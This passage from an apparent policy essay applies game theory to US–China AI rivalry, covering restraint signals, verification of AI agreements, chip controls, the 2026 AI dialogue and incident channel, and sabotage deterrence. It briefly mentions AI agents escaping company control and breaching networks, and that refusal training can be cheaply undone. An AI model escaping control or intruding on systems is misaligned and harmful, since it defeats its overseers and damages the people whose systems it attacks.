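Without a binding penalty, the rival has to estimate the chance that it will be dominated. Its expected loss is 100 multiplied by that chance if it waits and 10 if it attacks, so it attacks if the chance is above 10%. If the leader is certain to get a decisive advantage, and the rival believes there is a 30% chance that the leader is aggressive, the rival attacks.

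A real government would also doubt whether such an advantage was possible and whether the leader would reach it. If the government gives each a 50% chance, its chance of being dominated is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 7.5%, so it does not attack.

| Chance that an advantage is possible | Chance that the leader reaches it, if so | Fear of aggression above which the rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 10% |
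| 80% | 80% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 30% | 30% | None, it never attacks |

The leader therefore has to do less to reassure a rival that is unsure about the technology. In the third row, the leader only has to keep the rival's estimate of the chance of aggression below 40%.

These thresholds also assume that an attack always succeeds. If an attack stopped the leader's project only half the time, the rival would attack only if the chance of domination was above 20%. If war with a nuclear-armed leader meant a loss of 60, even an attack that always succeeded would be worthwhile only if the chance of domination was above 60%. Patell and Guest note that researchers disagree widely about how likely such a war is.

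A signal of restraint can backfire if it makes a decisive advantage seem closer. Patell and Guest propose giving Congress more information about secret weapons programmes that use AI, but they warn that the new rules might lead a rival to think such weapons were on the way. Suppose the rules lowered the rival's estimate of the chance of aggression from 30% to 20% but raised its estimate of each of the other two chances from 50% to 75%. Its estimate of the chance of domination would then rise from 7.5% to about 11%, and it would attack. Patell and Guest expect the benefits to outweigh this danger, because the rules would be only weak evidence of a decisive advantage.

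### Finding a large enough penalty

A public promise is the simplest way for a government to tie its hands, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained by it. Other countries usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, but a dominant state could ignore them. Patell and Guest think the state's reputation would still suffer, but probably too little to deter it from breaking the promise.

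Congress could raise the penalty for breaking a promise of restraint by insisting on a say before any attack, but the law would need careful wording. A bill introduced in 2014 defined a significant armed conflict as one that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. That definition might not cover an attack with AI weapons, which could involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

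A more unusual idea is to put AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American companies could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The United States would never need to take the chips home, so it could not simply wait to get them back before attacking. But if powerful AI made the United States vastly richer, it might not mind losing the chips. It could also try to take them back by force, although it would then have to attack its rival and the host at the same time.

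Patell and Guest also consider automatic penalties, such as a device that would cut the power to military data centres if it detected an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent. If one party reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended.

False alarms limit how large an automatic penalty can be. With a penalty of 60 and a 10% chance of a false alarm, a restrained leader loses 6 on average, which is still better than losing 10 in a war. With a 20% chance, the average loss is 12, so the leader would prefer war. A false alarm would also free an aggressive leader to dominate, because that leader would already have incurred the penalty.

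Instead of relying on penalties, the United States could try to build AI that would refuse to help it dominate another country. But developers cannot yet reliably make AI systems refuse requests. The systems would also have to build the same refusal into any successors they helped create. Even a system that refused might make scientific discoveries that others could turn into weapons.

### Signals that states and companies have sent

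Imbrie, Daniels and Toner apply the four kinds of costly signal to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), which they wrote for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Their examples include public policy statements (tying hands), facilities for testing AI (sunk costs), continuing checks on how data centres use their chips (instalment costs) and research into models that people can interpret (reducible costs).

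Most of these measures would not reassure a rival in the restraint game, because an aggressive state also wants its AI to be reliable. But spending on tests can show that a government takes the danger of losing control seriously. That would help reassure a rival that worried more about the government's carelessness than about its aims.

CSET's three case studies cover military AI, companies' release of large language models, and "democratic AI", which means building commitments to human rights and privacy into the technology. CSET warns that promoting democratic AI could cause a breach with partners that do not share those values and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy. Beijing might also misread the policy, meant to show allies that the United States has principles, as an attempt to organise them against China.

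The best-known example from the third case is Anthropic's decision to hold back its Claude model until another company had released a similar product. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner count the income Anthropic gave up as an instalment cost, and think the delay showed that the company was willing to avoid a careless rush. The delay partly resembles Kydd's gestures, because a company determined to lead would lose more by waiting than one that was not. But a company whose product was not ready would also have waited.

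Governments may treat a foreign company's actions as evidence of what its government wants. Patell and Guest cite research by W. Xiao, who found that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power after its AlphaGo system mastered Go. They have had more reason to think so since July 2025, when the Defense Department announced awards, with a ceiling of $200 million, to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A Chinese official could therefore take a hasty release by an American company as a sign that Washington was in a hurry.

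### Checking an agreement on AI

Domination would be hard to miss, so a promise not to dominate needs little monitoring. An agreement not to build dangerous AI needs much more. According to Patell and Guest, the rival would have to be sure both that the AI systems it knew about were safe and that there were no others. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) discusses how hard it is to prove negative claims like the second. A system that passed inspection might not stay safe, because anyone with access to its parameters can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests.

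Baker and colleagues are cautiously optimistic in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. One uses security features built into AI chips, and two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips. The other three rely on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers. Many of the technologies have not yet been built or thoroughly tested.

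Several weak checks can be strong together. Suppose each of the six has a 30% chance of detecting a violation and a 5% chance of wrongly flagging an honest state. If they are fully independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one will detect a violation, but also a 26% chance that at least one will flag an honest state. If mistrust starts at 0.3, it falls to about 0.06 when no check raises a flag and rises to about 0.59 when at least one does. A state should therefore investigate a flag before it abandons the agreement.

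The checks would be weaker if a state could defeat several of them at once, for example by tampering with chips that the monitoring devices relied on. They must also not reveal so much that the inspected state refuses them, a problem Coe and Vaynman found with inspections of military bases. Devices that reported only whether a state was keeping to the rules would ease that problem, provided both governments trusted them.

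### How chip controls look from the other side

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new limits covered chips in overseas data centres that Chinese organisations can rent, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

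A few days earlier, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, had accused the United States of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports, and had urged Washington not to divide countries into rival camps. But Beijing would object to the restrictions whatever it thought of American motives, so the editorial is weak evidence of how much Beijing fears those motives.

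In the restraint game, chip controls can raise the danger of war even if they reveal nothing about American aims, because they make it more likely that the United States will reach a decisive advantage before China can respond. If China raised its estimate of that chance from 50% to 80%, and left its other two estimates at 30% and 50%, the chance of domination would rise from 7.5% to 12%, which would give China reason to attack.

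Selling chips to China might work as a costly signal of restraint, because a state that planned to dominate its rival would lose more by helping it catch up. The United States still lets Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China under licence. But an aggressive government would also sell the H200 if it thought the chip was not good enough to threaten its lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese customers had ordered few H200s while China tried to build its own chips.

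### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

China's commerce ministry announced that China and the US had held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026 (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to keep exchanging views on the risks and benefits of AI and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents.

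*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and China calls them the "AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American title does not mean the talks are limited to systems that far surpass people.

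The incident channel could prevent some dangerous misperceptions. If an AI agent escaped an American company's control and broke into a Chinese network, the breach would look like an attack, even if nobody in Washington had ordered one. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions the agents that attacked Hugging Face and another OpenAI agent that, according to Australia, breached a government health data portal.

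A message saying that an intrusion was an accident is unconvincing if it comes after the victim has noticed, because a state that had ordered the attack could say the same. An earlier warning is more convincing, because a state that had ordered the attack would not want to alert its target. Suppose Beijing puts the chance that the American government is aggressive at 10%. An aggressive government has a 50% chance of ordering an intrusion in a given year, and a peaceful one has a 5% chance of an accident that looks the same. Washington warns Beijing before it notices the intrusion in 60% of accidents and 5% of deliberate attacks.

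| What Beijing sees | Chance that the American government is aggressive |
|---|---|
| An intrusion, with no channel in place | 53% |
| An intrusion, after an early warning | 8% |
| An intrusion, with a channel but no warning | 73% |

So the channel helps when Washington uses it, but makes its silence look more suspicious when it doesn't. Washington can warn of an accident only if it knows about it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring companies to report serious incidents to them. They would also have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. Without those rules, a government could look guilty for staying silent about an accident it didn't know had happened.

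In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release. This would give both governments more shared evidence about the dangers of AI. The two governments disagree more about international rules. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role. Trump has said that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he was reluctant to add new guardrails even as he agreed to the incident channel, because he wanted the United States to keep its lead.

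Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the meeting included this agreement. China's account said that AI should stay under human control but did not mention specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

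This could become a misunderstanding in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's sense. If China later used a weapon that chose its own targets, Washington might think China had broken a promise that Beijing believed it had never made. Neither government has explained what counts as human involvement or how the other could check it. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

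Even if both sides kept to the new agreement, it would do little to ease fears of domination, because a human could still order an attack. It is more useful against accidents, such as a machine mistaking an exercise for an attack and responding before anyone can stop it.

The two governments scheduled the next round of talks for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, doubts that the relationship can support much more than the September agreement. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That belief may discourage China from accepting limits, but in the restraint game it also makes war less likely, because a rival that expects to catch up has less reason to attack.

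### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose deterrence instead of reassurance. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing its data centres. Knowing this, no state would try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

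Deterrence has the advantage of not depending on the leader's aims, since a restrained leader and an aggressive one would both expect sabotage. In a later article, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argued that states cannot trust their rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that the article does not consider whether a state could earn that trust by showing restraint.

The threat is believable only if sabotage would be worth carrying out. Suppose the rival would lose 2 by sabotaging the project, instead of the 10 it would lose by going to war, and sabotage stops the project half the time. The rival would then use it whenever the chance of being dominated was above 4%. If sabotage worked only one time in five, the threshold would be 10%, the same as for a war that always stopped the project. If it worked half the time but also had a 5% chance of starting a war as bad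 as domination, the threshold would be 14%.

| Sabotage | Chance of domination above which the rival uses it |
|---|---|
| Costs 2, works half the time | 4% |
| Costs 2, works one time in five | 10% |
| Costs 2, works half the time, 5% chance of a disastrous war | 14% |

A rival's threat of sabotage is more believable when sabotage is effective and carries little risk, but a mistake is also more likely. At a threshold of 4%, the rival might sabotage a commercial data centre that it could not tell apart from a superintelligence project. If sabotage is unreliable or risky, the leader may doubt that the rival will carry it out.

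The rival also has to notice the project in time, and estimates of each country's progress can be wrong by months. A leading country that feared sabotage might move its data centres underground and tighten secrecy. Even a peaceful country would have reason to do this, but the rival could take it as a sign that the leading country was about to try for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that countries reduce such dangers by agreeing on what would provoke an attack, placing data centres far from cities and allowing inspections.

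Deterrence also requires some reassurance. Patell and Guest recall Schelling's point that a threat must come with a believable promise not to carry it out if the other side complies. If the leader in AI expected sabotage even when it stayed within the agreed limits, it would have no reason to respect them. To make the promise believable, the rival might have to accept a penalty for unprovoked sabotage, just as the leader would have to accept one for domination.

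The threat of sabotage would probably be most useful while the leader's project was still vulnerable. Once the leader had a decisive advantage, it could presumably protect its data centres, and only a penalty it still cared about would restrain it.
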